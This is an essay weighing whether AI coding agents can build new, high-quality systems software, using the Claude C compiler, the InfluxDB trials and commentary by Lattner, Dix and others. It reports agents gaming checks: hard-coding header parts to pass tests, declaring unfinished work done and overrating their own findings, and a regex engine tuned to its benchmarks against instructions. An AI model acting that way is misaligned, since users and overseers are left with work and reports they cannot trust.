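# Can AI coding agents replace human programmers in building new, high-quality systems software?

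## Systems software, coding agents and what "replace" could mean

Systems software is software that other programs run on or are built with, such as operating-system kernels, compilers, databases and language runtimes. The standard definition, from the entry *system software* (2015) in Electropedia, the International Electrotechnical Commission's vocabulary, is "application-independent software that supports the running of application software". Engineers usually include compilers as well, although a compiler finishes its work before the application starts. A few pieces of systems software become foundational tools that a great many other projects depend on. Examples are Git, which keeps the history of source code; SQLite, a small database that programmers embed in other programs; and LLVM, a toolkit for making compilers.

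Until recently, people wrote nearly all systems software by hand. Coding agents now write it too. These are language models that write code, run it with tools, read the result and repeat the process. Early in 2026, a group of them produced a C compiler. Some programmers take this as a sign that their trade is ending. Others reply that agents reassemble designs people worked out long ago and have produced no new foundational tool. The two camps often mean different things by the same words, especially "new" and "replace".

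### Why mistakes in it cost more

A kernel or database has to serve "any reasonable workload", as the software engineer Diomidis Spinellis wrote in *Systems Software* (2013), whereas the makers of an application know roughly what it is for. Systems software also runs for months on input from other machines, some of it crafted by attackers. Faults that require a rare combination of input, timing and internal state will therefore eventually occur, and they are hard to reproduce. Spinellis describes a system that mishandled 3 out of 7 million requests, where the cause could be found only with detailed logs.

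Often nobody notices the failure. When Spinellis was writing, two ordinary commands, one in GNU and one in Windows, lost their output without any error message if the disk was full. Silent failures can be worse in compilers. Chris Lattner (2026) points out in *The Claude C Compiler* that one incorrect transformation can silently produce wrong programs for everyone who uses the compiler. (Lattner created LLVM and now runs Modular, which sells software for AI computing, so he has a commercial stake in how programmers work.) A user whose program then misbehaves will look for the mistake in their own source code instead of the compiler.

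Systems software also stays in use for a long time. *Build to Last* (2025), an interview on the site of the teaching organisation fast.ai, introduces Lattner as someone whose code still runs the world decades after he wrote it. Over that time, other programs come to rely on every detail of how the software behaves, including details that nobody promised. Each new dependency makes a poor decision harder to undo.

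### One turn of the loop

In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) settled on this definition: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." The LLM, or large language model, only continues text. The harness, an ordinary program around the model, does the rest. It gives the model tools, carries out its tool calls and determines what text it receives. Michael Bolin (2026) of OpenAI describes the harness of Codex, the company's coding agent, in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*. Willison's *How coding agents work* gives much the same account of coding agents in general.

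For example, a file system that stores data in blocks of 4,096 bytes might fail a single test. The test writes 6,000 bytes to a file, shortens the file to 5,000 bytes, extends it to 6,000 again and reads it back. The last 1,000 bytes should be zeros, but the old data reappears.

A programmer types a request to fix this. The harness builds a prompt from standing instructions, a list of the available tools, the current directory, and the request. The model returns a tool call, a piece of structured text containing a command, in this case the one that runs the test. The harness runs the command and appends the output to the prompt, so the model's next input includes the position of the first wrong byte. The model then makes one call to search for the truncation code and another to read it. That code lowers the file's recorded length but leaves the old bytes in the last block. The model outputs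 an edit that makes the code fill the rest of the block with zeros, then a call to rerun the test, which passes.

Running the whole test suite reveals a regression, something that worked before the change and fails after it. When the new length is exactly 4,096 bytes, the file has no partly used block, and the edit writes zeros into a block that no longer belongs to the file. The model adds a condition, the suite passes, and the model outputs an ordinary message with no tool call, which ends the turn.

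A turn can include hundreds of tool calls. The model retains nothing between calls, so the harness resends the whole conversation each time, and the conversation keeps growing. It must fit within the context window, the most text the model can process at once. When the conversation nears a set limit, Codex replaces it with a shorter version.

The test in this example is an oracle, which is any check that establishes whether a program's output is right. Other oracles include a reference program, a mathematical proof, and a conformance suite, which is a large set of tests that every implementation of one specification should pass. An oracle can miss errors it doesn't check for. In this example, the old bytes can still come back if the power fails after the new length has reached the disk but before the zeros have. The imaginary test suite would miss this because none of its tests cuts the power.

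### Many agents at once

In mid-2025 Willison described a skilled person who gave the agent a clear task, almost always found the result unsatisfactory, and prompted it again. Without that person, he wrote, the agent was "useless". The larger harnesses of 2026 run unattended for days or weeks.

Nicholas Carlini describes the simplest design in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*. Carlini works at Anthropic, which sells the Claude models that wrote the compiler. A short script repeatedly starts an agent, waits for it to finish and starts another. Several scripts run in parallel, and each agent works in its own container, an isolated environment with its own copy of the code. To claim a task, an agent writes a text file into a shared folder. If two agents claim the same task, Git rejects the second claim. The agent does the work, merges the others' changes with its own,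 sends the result to the shared repository and removes the file. Each new agent starts with an empty context, so Carlini instructs the agents to keep progress notes in the repository. Some agents had ongoing roles, such as merging duplicate code or criticising the design.

Claims of this kind became a bottleneck at Cursor, which sells a code editor with built-in agents. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Wilson Lin reports that agents held their claims for too long, that twenty agents did the work of two or three, and that agents of equal standing kept to small, safe changes. Lin's team switched to a hierarchy in which planners explore the code and create tasks, each worker completes one task and ignores the rest, and a judge decides at the end of each cycle whether to continue.

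Dividing the work among agents also allows one agent to check another's work. In one long session, a model may declare a job done after finishing only part of it, rate its own findings too highly, or drift from the goal as successive summaries drop details. Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026) describes these problems and proposes having the model write a script that assigns each fix to one agent and the review of that fix to another.

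### How models learn to write code

Training begins with existing code. The model learns to predict the next token, or fragment of text, across a very large body of material. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes source code from GitHub in 370 programming languages, with about 600 billion tokens of it arranged as whole repositories so that the model can learn how files depend on one another.

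The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task several times, a program grades the attempts, and training raises the probability of whatever led to good grades. The Qwen Team made many such tasks from old bug fixes on GitHub. They took the broken code, the repair and the accompanying tests from each fix, and an agent built an environment in which the tests had to distinguish the broken version from the repaired one. They also created about 800,000 more tasks by planting bugs in working code.

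Suppose the truncation bug is one of these tasks, with a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and three of eight attempts pass. The average reward is 3/8, or 0.375. A common form of the method scores each attempt by its difference from that average: +0.625 for a pass and −0.375 for a failure. Training then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the choices in the passing attempts more likely and those in the failing attempts less likely. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026) describes rewarding brevity and sound engineering practice as well as passing tests.

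Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, named three conditions for this kind of practice: it must be possible to start over, make many attempts, and grade each one automatically (quoted in Willison, 2025). Programming meets them unusually well. The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) describes generating code from written descriptions as a task with "relatively cheap oracle feedback".

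Sceptics point to the existing code used in this training, and expect a model that learned from old compilers to write an old compiler. Their opponents point to reinforcement learning, which can lead a model to solutions that no person wrote, provided that a program can grade them. How far beyond existing solutions it can take a model is unsettled. On one account, reinforcement learning only makes a model pick more reliably among solutions it could already produce. If so, the average attempt would improve, but the chance that at least one of many attempts succeeds would hardly change. The Cursor team saw both rise, which counts against that account for their own model on their own tasks. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), which studies mathematical reasoning, still treats the question as open. Even if a model can produce a wider range of correct bug fixes, that does not show it can come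 up with a new idea about how to build a file system.

### What counts as new, and as good

Two kinds of project come up repeatedly in the dispute, ports and from-scratch builds. A port translates an existing program into another language and keeps its behaviour, so the new program can be checked against the old one. Agents did this when they moved Bun, a JavaScript runtime that Anthropic owns, from Zig to Rust. A from-scratch build starts from an empty repository, though the kind of program may be very familiar. For example, Claude agents wrote a C compiler from scratch when C compilers had existed for more than fifty years.

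A compiler like that may be new only in the sense that nobody had written those particular lines before, since new code can follow a known design from end to end. An agent might instead find a better solution to an objective that somebody has already stated, such as a rule for placing blocks on a disk that makes a given workload run faster than any earlier rule. People can measure whether it has. A new abstraction is much rarer. It divides a problem in a way that lets people use a component without knowing how it works inside, and others then build on it. Files, for example, let a program store a named run of bytes without dealing with the blocks that hold them. Lattner has abstractions in mind when he writes that "Implementing known abstractions is not the same as inventing new ones." People can tell whether an abstraction is good only as others adopt it, which usually takes years. The lack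 of an example from agents so far is therefore weaker evidence than it sounds, though optimists still have no case to point to.

Quality also covers several properties that are easy to confuse. The repair to the file system is correct if the file reads back properly in all circumstances, including after a power cut. An agent could have passed the test by copying the whole file at every truncation, but that would be unbearably slow on a file of many gigabytes. The repair also affects security, because someone who cuts a password from the end of a file and later shares the file expects the password to be gone. Languages such as C add a further danger because they lack memory safety, the guarantee that a program never reads or writes memory it should not, so a small slip can give an attacker control of the machine. Finally, the repair should be easy to maintain, and a programmer ten years on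 will find one condition in the truncation code more easily than twenty scattered through the code that reads files.

The failing test measured only part of correctness and nothing else. The Cursor team similarly complains that coding benchmarks generally measure mostly whether code works, while developers also care about readability, response time and cost.

### What could be replaced

Typing code is the easiest part of a programmer's job to give up. In *Farewell, programming*, a teacher of reactive programming expects 2026 to be the last year of writing code by hand and perhaps one of the last of reading it. Implementing a design involves much more than typing. If someone asks for a file system with a journal and 4,096-byte blocks, the implementer settles everything else needed to make it work. Choosing the design means deciding whether there should be a journal, or whether the product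 needs its own file system at all. The boundary between implementing a design and choosing one is not sharp. Carlini, for example, specified one feature of the compiler's internal representation and left most of the other details to the agents.

Someone also has to answer for the software when it loses a customer's data. Willison argued in 2025 that accountability remains unique to human staff, and cited a 1979 IBM training slide: "A computer can never be held accountable". Lattner holds his own engineers responsible for correctness, design and long-term upkeep, whether or not they wrote the code themselves. Accountability depends more on law and institutions than on ability, and a better model alone would not change that.

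Paul Dix, whose company sells a database, argues for replacement in his essay *The end of programming*, which Willison (2026) quoted in August. Dix writes that AI, given a verification system and proper direction, can produce highly complex software and "continue to refine it until it just works". In the terms above, he claims that agents can take over typing and implementation, and reach high quality, wherever people can supply an oracle and a direction. The sceptics claim that agents have produced no new abstraction that others build on, and hence no new foundational tool, and that people still choose the design.

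Both claims could be true. Most systems programmers never invent an abstraction, and Spinellis's first advice to application programmers considering writing systems software was "don't", because most of what they need already exists. Agents could take over most of the paid work without coming up with any new ideas. They could also find a better algorithm without replacing any maintainers, because someone still has to review it, integrate it and take responsibility for it.

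The claims conflict when either side goes further. For programming to end altogether, agents must choose designs well, but Dix's condition of "proper direction" leaves that to someone else. The sceptics assume that design can be separated from implementation, but programmers often discover that a design is wrong, or find a better one, while writing the code, so whoever implements a system may also end up doing much of the design.

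## The argument that agents rebuild what already exists

Anthropic published the Claude C compiler with its full history, so anyone can see what design the agents chose. Lattner, who ran Modular at the time, reviewed the compiler in February 2026, and other sceptics have since cited his review. Qualcomm, a chip company, later bought Modular and made him an executive vice president (Qualcomm, 2026).

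The review contains two arguments that are easy to confuse, one based on what the reviewer saw in the code and the other on how models learn. Other sceptics add that, with so many agents at work, somebody should by now have noticed an important new tool that one of them made. Any of these three arguments could be wrong even if the other two were right.

### What Lattner found in the code

The first large commit already laid out the basic architecture, which is the one that university courses teach. The compiler parses the source text, turns it into an intermediate representation (the form in which a compiler holds a program while improving it), runs a series of passes over that, and writes machine code. Lattner calls the design "LLVM-like", and some of its names match LLVM's. An instruction named GetElementPtr computes the address of a field in a structure or an item in an array, and a pass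 named Mem2Reg moves variables from memory into registers. Any compiler writer has to solve these problems but could call the solutions anything, so the shared names are better evidence than the shared structure that the design derives from LLVM. The design documents also discuss how LLVM and GCC, the GNU compiler, do things. A little of the similarity may come from the one feature that Carlini specified.

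Lattner concludes that Claude "effectively translated large swaths" of LLVM and GCC into Rust. The compiler writer Derek Jones, who runs the blog Shape of Code, began with a similar suspicion. In *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (2026), he reports searching for a selection of the comments in the source and finding no matches. The two findings are compatible, because a translation from C++ into Rust could easily have new comments. The search is evidence against word-for-word copying of those passages but leaves open where the design came from. The code's style was also unusual for a compiler, with chains of function calls ending in a function that only assigned a value.

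Lattner found the mistakes most revealing. The optimiser reads and edits the assembly text that the compiler has generated, when it should work on the intermediate representation, where the program's structure is still explicit. He calls the code generator a "toy". The parser copes badly with invalid input, although part of a compiler's job is to detect invalid code and hint at what is wrong, as the LLVM Project Blog's *Amazing feats of Clang Error Recovery* (2010) explains. The worst flaw, in his view, is that the compiler seems not to parse system headers. These files describe an operating system's functions to C programs and are full of awkward constructions. The agents hard-coded the parts that their tests needed, so a program that needs any other part is likely to fail. Lattner infers that the agents were aiming to pass the tests, whereas a person would have built something general.

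Shape of Code describes a similar fault. The source contains code for common subexpression elimination, which computes a repeated expression once and reuses the result, but the machine code from a few trial programs showed that the compiler never does it. A test that checks only the compiled program's output will miss this, because the output is the same either way.

The compiler also accepts many programs that it should reject, such as ones that do arithmetic on whole structures or declare the same variable twice in one scope. Jones blames the training data, which consists of source code that compiles and so contains no such errors. The agents' tests are at least as plausible a cause. The Linux kernel and other working projects contain no such errors either, so compiling them could not have revealed the missing checks. There are freely available tests for the 80 groups of rules in the C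 standard that a compiler must enforce. If agents quickly added the missing checks once they had those tests, the training data could be ruled out as the cause.

Lattner expects the compiler to generalise poorly beyond its tests. Regehr (2026) tested this in March. His research group makes Csmith and YARPGen, which generate random C programs to catch miscompilations, or silent compiler errors. An earlier bug report showed that the Claude compiler mistranslated 14 of 101 programs from Csmith and 5 of 101 from YARPGen. Regehr ran YARPGen in a loop, cut each failing program down to a few lines, and told OpenAI's Codex to fix the bug and add a regression test. He gave it no advice, and he does not write Rust. After eleven fixes, no miscompilations appeared in about 200,000 more programs from YARPGen or about 200,000 from Csmith. The Csmith result is stronger evidence because none of the fixes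 had come from Csmith's programs.

In a typical one of the eleven bugs, the compiler assumed that many unsigned 32-bit numbers would fit into the signed range, which stops at 2,147,483,647, so it used a division shortcut that fails above that point. Regehr describes most of the bugs as what someone would write after not reading the standard closely. He had thought it quite possible that the compiler was so specialised to its first tests that nobody could repair it, but he found that it could be repaired for the part of C that the two generators cover. To that extent, Lattner was too pessimistic. The experiment did not cover system headers or speed. Regehr adds that the compiler does not optimise and that people who work on production compilers would not consider it even a useful prototype.

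The compiler's code is good evidence of what agents build by default when someone asks for a familiar thing, but weak evidence of what they would do with a request that no familiar design could meet. When Lattner's review came up on the forum Tildes, a reader pointed out that the project had never been trying to invent compiler techniques. The C standard fixes what a C compiler must do, and Carlini wanted one that could compile existing programs. Human students with the same assignment would probably also have handed in something conventional, and Lattner himself compares the result to the early work of a strong undergraduate team.

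The evidence is also dated. Lattner reviewed code written by Opus 4.6, which was new in February 2026, and a later model might well parse the headers and repair the optimiser. His argument about how models learn depends less directly on the model version.

### Why training might keep models near the centre

Lattner calls language models "distribution followers". Most of the compilers a model sees in training divide the work in the same way, so the model writes something close to the typical design. He compares this to a model writing Shakespearean prose, which it can do because its training text contains so much Shakespeare, even though literature has continued to develop since the 1600s. In April, on the Refactoring Podcast (2026), he said more bluntly that the compiler had "no novelty" and worked because the training set held a huge number of C compilers.

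Some critics attacked the compiler for learning from earlier ones. Lattner calls that criticism ridiculous, since he learned from GCC when he built Clang, the C and C++ compiler that runs on LLVM. He also concedes that the agents' work is a milestone and real progress. Earlier tools could write a function or fill in a missing piece, whereas these agents kept a whole architecture consistent across its subsystems.

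The concession about GCC makes his argument harder to defend. If studying GCC did not stop Lattner from building something new, it cannot by itself be what stops a model. Recombining old parts cannot by itself disqualify agents either, because it would also disqualify SQLite, LLVM and Bun. SQLite implements SQL, a language from the 1970s. LLVM's representation uses a form that researchers, several of them at IBM, worked out in the 1980s. Bun runs JavaScript on an engine taken from Apple's browser. The makers of these tools each added a combination that other people then found they needed.

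So Lattner needs another difference between the engineer and the model, and he points to feedback. Agents do well when success is clear and measurable, such as when the program compiles, the tests pass or the code runs faster. Somebody inventing an abstraction has no such measure yet. "There is no test suite for an idea that does not exist", he writes. An agent then has nothing to test its attempts against, and will presumably fall back on whatever its training makes most likely.

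Shape of Code uses arithmetic to show how much agents gain when the measures exist. The compiler has 351 source files. Suppose a model has a 90 per cent chance of getting each file right, independently of the others. Its chance of getting them all right in one go is 0.9³⁵¹, or about one in 10¹⁶. Now suppose the compiler is divided into 32 phases of about 11 files each, and a test can recognise a correct phase. One attempt at a phase succeeds with probability 0.9¹¹, or about 0.31, so thirteen attempts have a 99 per cent chance of including at least one success. With thirteen attempts at each phase, the model would complete the whole compiler roughly three times out of four.

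Real files are not independent, and the 90 per cent is only a rough figure from coding benchmarks. But in this calculation, success goes from hopeless to likely only because of the boundaries between phases and the tests at each boundary. People worked out those boundaries over decades. The calculation illustrates Lattner's point, because someone who wants to divide the problem in a new way starts without them.

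Human inventors also start without a test suite. *Build to Last* dates the beginning of LLVM to the Christmas break of 2000, when Lattner was asking what a compiler infrastructure would need in order to support languages that did not exist yet. He could not test it on Swift or Rust, so he relied on his judgement about what an unknown language would require. The real test came years later, when those languages were built on LLVM. Invention without a test suite is therefore possible but depends on judgement, and the argument holds only if models lack that judgement and cannot acquire it.

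Some of Lattner's experience points that way. In *Build to Last* he describes a senior engineer who asked an agent to fix a reported bug. The agent's change removed the symptom, but it put a lot of code in the wrong place and would have replaced one bug with several that were harder to understand. Six months later, on the Refactoring Podcast, he said that the tools had become far more reliable, but that he still had not seen one take a general idea of a direction and carry it through. These impressions are some evidence, but they come from one very experienced engineer using the models of late 2025 and early 2026, and they cannot establish that training can't produce this kind of judgement.

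There may also be a partial substitute for the missing test suite. Once someone proposes an abstraction, people can test its consequences. They can rewrite existing programs to use it and see whether the code gets shorter or slower, or check whether a component written for one purpose works unchanged for another. An ambitious harness might ask agents for a hundred ways of dividing up a compiler, and have other agents build three small languages on each. The score would capture only part of what makes an abstraction good, and agents would tend to raise it at the expense of the rest. Anthropic's Carlini gives the same warning about ordinary tests, saying that Claude will solve the wrong problem unless the check is nearly perfect. Even so, Lattner had no such measure in 2000, so a rough one would be an improvement.

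### What a rewrite leaves behind

Oren Eini's objection concerns trust more than originality. He runs the database company RavenDB, so he has a mature codebase of his own to defend. In *The 'Million AI Monkeys' Hypothesis & Real-World Projects* (2026), he answers the writer John Rush, who had predicted the end of open-source software because AI could rewrite any project and companies could sell the result as their own. The title refers to the thought experiment in which monkeys hitting typewriter keys at random eventually produce Shakespeare.

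Eini says that translating a program into another language is useful but not new in kind, since Visual Studio 2005, Microsoft's programming environment, already came with a converter from Java to C#. Writing a program from scratch is different, and here he relies on Lattner's review. He considers many of the C compiler's problems architectural and too deep for anyone to "just fix". He also guesses, without giving figures, that producing a production-grade compiler with AI would cost about as much as writing one directly. Regehr's eleven fixes are some evidence against this, since an agent made them with hardly any help, but Regehr did not attempt the harder job of rebuilding the optimiser.

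Eini's best evidence is vinext, a version of the web framework Next.js that Cloudflare rebuilt with AI in about a week. Within days of the announcement, people found several critical vulnerabilities in it. New projects often have vulnerabilities, but some of these were ones that the Next.js developers had already fixed. A mature program contains years of such fixes, and a rewrite can reproduce the design without them. Cloudflare called vinext highly experimental, but it also had customers using it in production.

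A second comparison is more relevant to foundational tools. OpenClaw, a program that connects a language model to someone's mail and chat accounts, has about half a million lines of code, most of it generated by AI. NanoClaw does a similar job with about 500 lines, because it has a model add each connection when the user asks for it. When a flaw in OpenClaw let a website take control of the agent, its developers could repair it in one place. Every NanoClaw user has slightly different code, which may or may not have the same flaw, so no single repair will work for all of them.

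Eini takes this as a reason to keep using shared, mature software. It may also mean that agents reduce the demand for new shared tools, even if they could make good ones. A programmer who can have an agent write a small private database in an afternoon has less reason to adopt somebody else's, and a tool becomes foundational only if many people adopt it. If no new SQLite appears, the cause may be lower demand.

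Eini argues that generated code is worth almost nothing until someone has checked it, while reviewed code is worth as much as ever. Elsewhere he calls agents "genuinely great". According to daily.dev's *Agents, code reviews and the bottleneck shift oh my*, a summary of a post on his blog, agents at RavenDB finished one feature in two days that the team had expected to take a month, and another in a week that it had expected to take three months. Developers then had 30,000 lines to read. The agents were working in an established system, with people who knew what good code in it looked like.

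This argument is limited as a prediction of what agents can eventually do, because code that people write also starts out untested. SQLite had no more real-world testing in its first week than vinext did, and it earned its reputation through years of use and repair. Agent-written software could do the same if someone keeps maintaining it. Eini's point is strongest against the idea that code generated in a week can immediately replace a mature project.

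### How much the missing tools prove

In May 2026 the blogger gizmo64k published an essay titled *Where are the vibecoded Photoshops?* Vibecoding means having a model write a program while paying little attention to the code. If agents can build major new software, some should have appeared by now, given how many people are using them. Photoshop is an application, but one could ask the same question about systems software, such as a new Git or a new LLVM.

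Agents can plainly write code, so a sceptic who argues this way has to explain what they lack. A month earlier, *Shigeru Miyamoto has probably never compiled a line of code* (gizmo64k, 2026) had suggested an answer by dividing programming into three levels. Syntax is the ability to write correct statements. Flow is the ability to choose well among correct programs, for instance by preferring an ugly method that takes three milliseconds to a beautiful one that takes twenty minutes. Architecture consists of the large decisions that determine whether a system works as a whole, and gizmo64k locates innovation there. The essay's example is Miyamoto, the Nintendo game designer, who made such decisions for decades while others wrote the code. An agent could be excellent at syntax and good at flow but still never produce a program like Photoshop, because that also requires architecture.

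But gizmo64k also writes that a bad architecture may fall apart silently two years later, and that people usually cannot tell until it is too late. By the same reasoning, recognising a good architecture would take about as long. The long-running harnesses have existed only since about the beginning of 2026, so people have had at most a year to look for masterpieces built with them.

Foundational tools written by people took longer than that to reach wide use. Linus Torvalds began Git in April 2005, and the Linux kernel moved to it within months, but it spread widely only from about 2008, when GitHub opened. SQLite dates from 2000 and reached a mass public in 2007 inside the iPhone. Lattner started LLVM at the end of 2000, and in 2011 Apple made the LLVM-based compiler Clang the default in its developer tools. Bun was the quickest, starting in 2021 and reaching version 1.0 in 2023. These delays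 are roughly 3, 7, 11 and 2 years, but "wide use" has no exact date, and a stricter judge would put all of these later, Bun especially. Mojo, the programming language designed by Lattner's company, Modular, took about three years to go from its first release in 2023 to version 1.0 in 2026.

These delays make it possible to estimate how strongly a year in which no foundational tool from agents comes into wide use suggests that agents cannot originate one. The other numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that agents can or cannot originate foundational tools. If agents can, they start one tool that will become foundational at the beginning of every year, and each is equally likely to take 2, 3, 7 or 11 years to come into wide use. If they cannot, no such tool ever appears.

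After one year, the only such project would be a year old. All four delays are longer than that, so people would see nothing even if agents were fully capable. After five years, there would be five projects, aged one to five years. The three oldest would each have a one-in-two chance of still being obscure, since two of the four delays are longer than their ages. The two-year-old would have a three-in-four chance, and the newest would certainly be obscure. The chance of seeing nothing is then ½ × ½ × ½ × ¾ × 1, or about 0.09. If the person starts with even odds that agents are capable, and q is the chance of seeing nothing if they are, Bayes' rule gives a new probability of q / (q + 1) after seeing nothing.

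| Years with no new tool | Chance of this if agents are capable | Probability that agents are capable |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 50% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.75 | 43% |
| 3 | 0.38 | 27% |
| 4 | 0.19 | 16% |
| 5 | 0.09 | 9% |

On these assumptions, one empty year should change nobody's mind, and five should nearly settle the matter.

The result depends heavily on how often capable agents would start a foundational tool, and optimists can fairly reply that people rarely do, since most human projects, including many good ones, never become foundational. Say that one serious systems project in 10,000 does, and that agents build 500 such projects a year. They would start a future foundational tool only about once in twenty years, and five years without one would lower the probability only from 50 per cent to 48.

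Optimists cannot rely on that reply and also stress how cheap and fast agents are, because low cost should lead to far more projects and speed should shorten the delay. If every delay in the example were half as long, two empty years would count for as much as three do in the table. It is hard to say how far the delay can shrink, because much of it is the time other people take to trust a tool and build on it. Agents shorten that time only if they also adopt the tool themselves.

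The two sides would also have to agree on when a tool counts as an agent's work. Suppose an engineer thinks of the central idea for a new database while discussing it with an agent, the agent writes all the code, and half the industry depends on the database by 2031. A sceptic could credit the engineer and count another year without a qualifying tool, while an optimist could credit the agent. The code and its commit history would not show whether the idea came from the engineer or the agent.

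## The argument that programming work is ending, and the view that it moves to design

In *The end of programming*, Paul Dix (2026) predicts that people will continue to supply the ideas and agents will do nearly everything after that. He expects writing code by hand to die out, along with peer code review before release. He thinks people will check what a program does, but won't write or read most of its code. He expects plenty of bad code, "a mountain of slop", but also a great deal of well-engineered software that nobody has read in detail.

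### Checking results instead of reading code

Dix argues that once people have built a verification system for a program and given the agents a direction, the agents can run the program, find what fails, repair it and run it again, for as long as someone pays. His main example is the translation of Bun into Rust, which now runs on millions of developers' machines. Agents could compare the new Bun with the old one, and he acknowledges that critics think this made the job easy. He replies that they are underrating the result, because a good verification system should allow the same kind of refinement in other programs.

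Dix also draws on what engineers at Anthropic and OpenAI write in public. They each ship dozens or hundreds of changes a week, and nobody can closely read that much code while also writing their own. Dix infers that they now spend their time on prompts, harnesses and verification tools, and that this is what they mean by "loops". Armin Ronacher, who created the web framework Flask, described such a loop in June 2026. It resembles Carlini's restarting script, but the harness also checks whether the task is really finished and continues it if it isn't. Dix thinks other programmers will have the same experience in about a year, once they can use the best models as freely as the labs' staff do now.

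Programmers already run code they don't read, since hardly any of them look at the machine code a compiler produces. But a compiler starts from source code, whose meaning the language largely fixes, and only has to preserve that meaning. A request in English leaves most details open, so the verification system has to specify them, and someone has to write that system. Bun's developers, for example, had built up its tests over years. If that work counts as programming, Dix is describing a change in what programmers write, and "the end of programming" is a stronger phrase than his argument supports. He could answer that agents write tests too, but his own trials provide only a little evidence about whether they write the right ones.

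### Two features for InfluxDB

Dix founded InfluxData, whose database InfluxDB stores timestamped measurements, such as sensor readings. He had Anthropic's Fable 5 add two features to a separate copy of the database.

One feature makes the data in InfluxDB available to other programs through Iceberg, an open format for large tables. The agents had to implement Iceberg's web interface and imitate S3, Amazon's storage service. They also had to change the compactor, the part of InfluxDB that reorganises stored data, so that it also produced Iceberg files. Dix worked out the requirements and the rough architecture, then told the model to delegate the work to sub-agents, trigger code reviews and supervise the process itself. After 14 hours he had a working version, with thousands of lines of code and tests. He then told the model to test it on a running cluster, with two existing programs, DuckDB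 and PyIceberg, reading the tables from outside. The model fixed a few bugs and confirmed that everything worked.

The other feature, edge replication, lets small InfluxDB installations at remote sites periodically send compressed data to a central cluster. Dix laid out the architecture, gave examples of what users should see, and worked out the design with the model. After 28 hours, most of it worked. He then had the model deploy it on the company's test machines, watch the metrics and logs, and fix what went wrong. After a few short rounds, it worked from end to end, and it was still running months later.

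Dix admits that his company has not shipped either feature and does not support them, and that he would not call them production-ready. He still disagrees that AI only delivers prototypes sooner, because he considers a prototype to be working software that will improve with more use and testing. Both trials ran on a subscription with a weekly limit, and he says the company cannot afford the hundreds of thousands of dollars that unlimited use would cost.

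The trials are good evidence that agents can build a large, well-described feature in a mature database and get it working. They are weaker evidence about design, because Dix supplied the architecture and had long experience of the product. The two features also differed in how well they could be checked. Iceberg has a public specification and independent programs that read it, so DuckDB would probably have failed to read a badly formed table. Replication had no outside reference and could be checked only through metrics and logs. It took twice as long and needed more repair afterwards. This is consistent with agents doing best when there is a reliable way to check their work, but two features of different sizes are not enough to establish this.

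Metrics and logs also show only some kinds of failure. Suppose the central cluster stores a block of data, but the confirmation is lost on its way back to the remote site. The site sends the block again, and a badly designed system counts it twice, while every graph still looks normal. An experienced database engineer would test for this by cutting the connection at that moment, so a person who checks only results still needs to know which tests to ask for.

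Improvement through use has a statistical limit as well. Spinellis's example was a system that mishandled 3 out of 7 million requests. If each request fails independently with probability p, the chance of seeing no failure in n requests is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5 per cent when n is about 3/p. For p = 3/7,000,000, n is about 7 million, so Dix would need about that many requests in a row without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that his features failed less often than that system. Silent failures would not be counted, however widely the software is used. A runtime on millions of machines can handle 7 million requests quickly, but a feature on a few test machines may take months and is tested only under the conditions on those machines.

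Dix's opinion has changed quickly. The Changelog's podcast episode *Building the machine that builds the machine* (February 2026) describes him as having returned to coding by hand for a while. An update adds that he was letting AI write code again, with much more oversight. Six months later he was predicting that people would stop reading AI-written code. He attributes the change to Fable 5, which he thinks crossed a threshold. He may be right, but this means his forecast rests on recent experience with one model.

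### Claims from inside a laboratory

Boris Cherny created and still runs Claude Code, the coding agent that Anthropic sells, so he has an obvious interest in how people see such tools. Huxiu's *Claude Code创始人Boris Cherny* (2026), a Chinese account of an August talk, reports that he called programming close to solved for most development tasks. His method is to give the model a goal, constraints, a definition of "finished" and a way to check its work, such as tests or screenshots. Anthropic runs 20 to 30 automatic routines every day that delete dead code, add tests and merge duplicate abstractions, so agents are beginning to take over maintenance too.

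Cherny also suggests that skill in directing agents may not last. Anthropic removed more than 80 per cent of Claude Code's standing instructions for its model Opus 5, and in some experiments the model did better without them. Cherny advises developers to delete their configuration every six months and restore only the parts the model repeatedly fails without. Programmers who hope to switch from writing code to writing elaborate harnesses might therefore soon have to change their work again.

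Cherny does not expect people to disappear from the process. In a May interview, which Huxiu's *Anthropic Claude Code负责人* (2026) summarises, he said that he no longer writes code and has one Claude prompt others. Agents write all of Claude Code, but people decide the product's direction, and he expects a person to stay at the end of the chain however long it becomes. A month later, according to *Boris Cherny, le créateur de « Claude Code »*, an article on the French site Developpez.com, he conceded that having AI write all the code was becoming "problematic" for companies. He also said that the share of code AI writes was no longer a useful measure of its effect.

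Others, such as the engineer in Hale (2026), *Microsoft engineer claims 'typing code is absolutely over'*, claim only that typing code is over. Cherny goes further but still leaves the choice of product to people. His evidence comes mostly from Claude Code, an application whose makers can quickly ship a new version when something breaks. Shipping a new version of a file system would not restore data a customer had already lost.

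### What becomes worth building

Making code easier to produce may change which programs are worth writing, and leave people to choose among them. Dan Luu's *We should be more ambitious with the software we build* (October 2026) supports this view with tools he made for himself. Luu has worked on processors and on the index behind Microsoft's Bing search engine, but says he knows nothing about compilers or text-matching algorithms. His title comes from Michael Malis, who is using AI to rebuild the database Postgres in Rust.

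Luu began by asking what would slow his computer down if his coding model ran ten to a hundred times faster. He identified ripgrep (a program that searches files for text), Rust compilation, and the overhead of the operating system and its file system.

For the searches, Luu had an agent write a regex engine, the component that matches patterns against text. He explains in *The benchmarkpocalypse* that the agent ran in a loop for a month, with instructions not to tailor the engine to its benchmarks but without real supervision. After about two weeks, the engine was as fast as Rust's regex library, probably the fastest general-purpose one in the world. After another two weeks, it was 1.4 times as fast. Luu then tried it on a different set of searches. It was 10 times slower than the Rust library on the searches it finished, and the others ran so long that he stopped waiting.

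He told the agent that he was also judging it on a hidden set of benchmarks, and the engine became more general. It now finished every search but was about 2.4 times slower overall, and 4 times slower on the searches he thought mattered. He sees no reason to use it as a general library.

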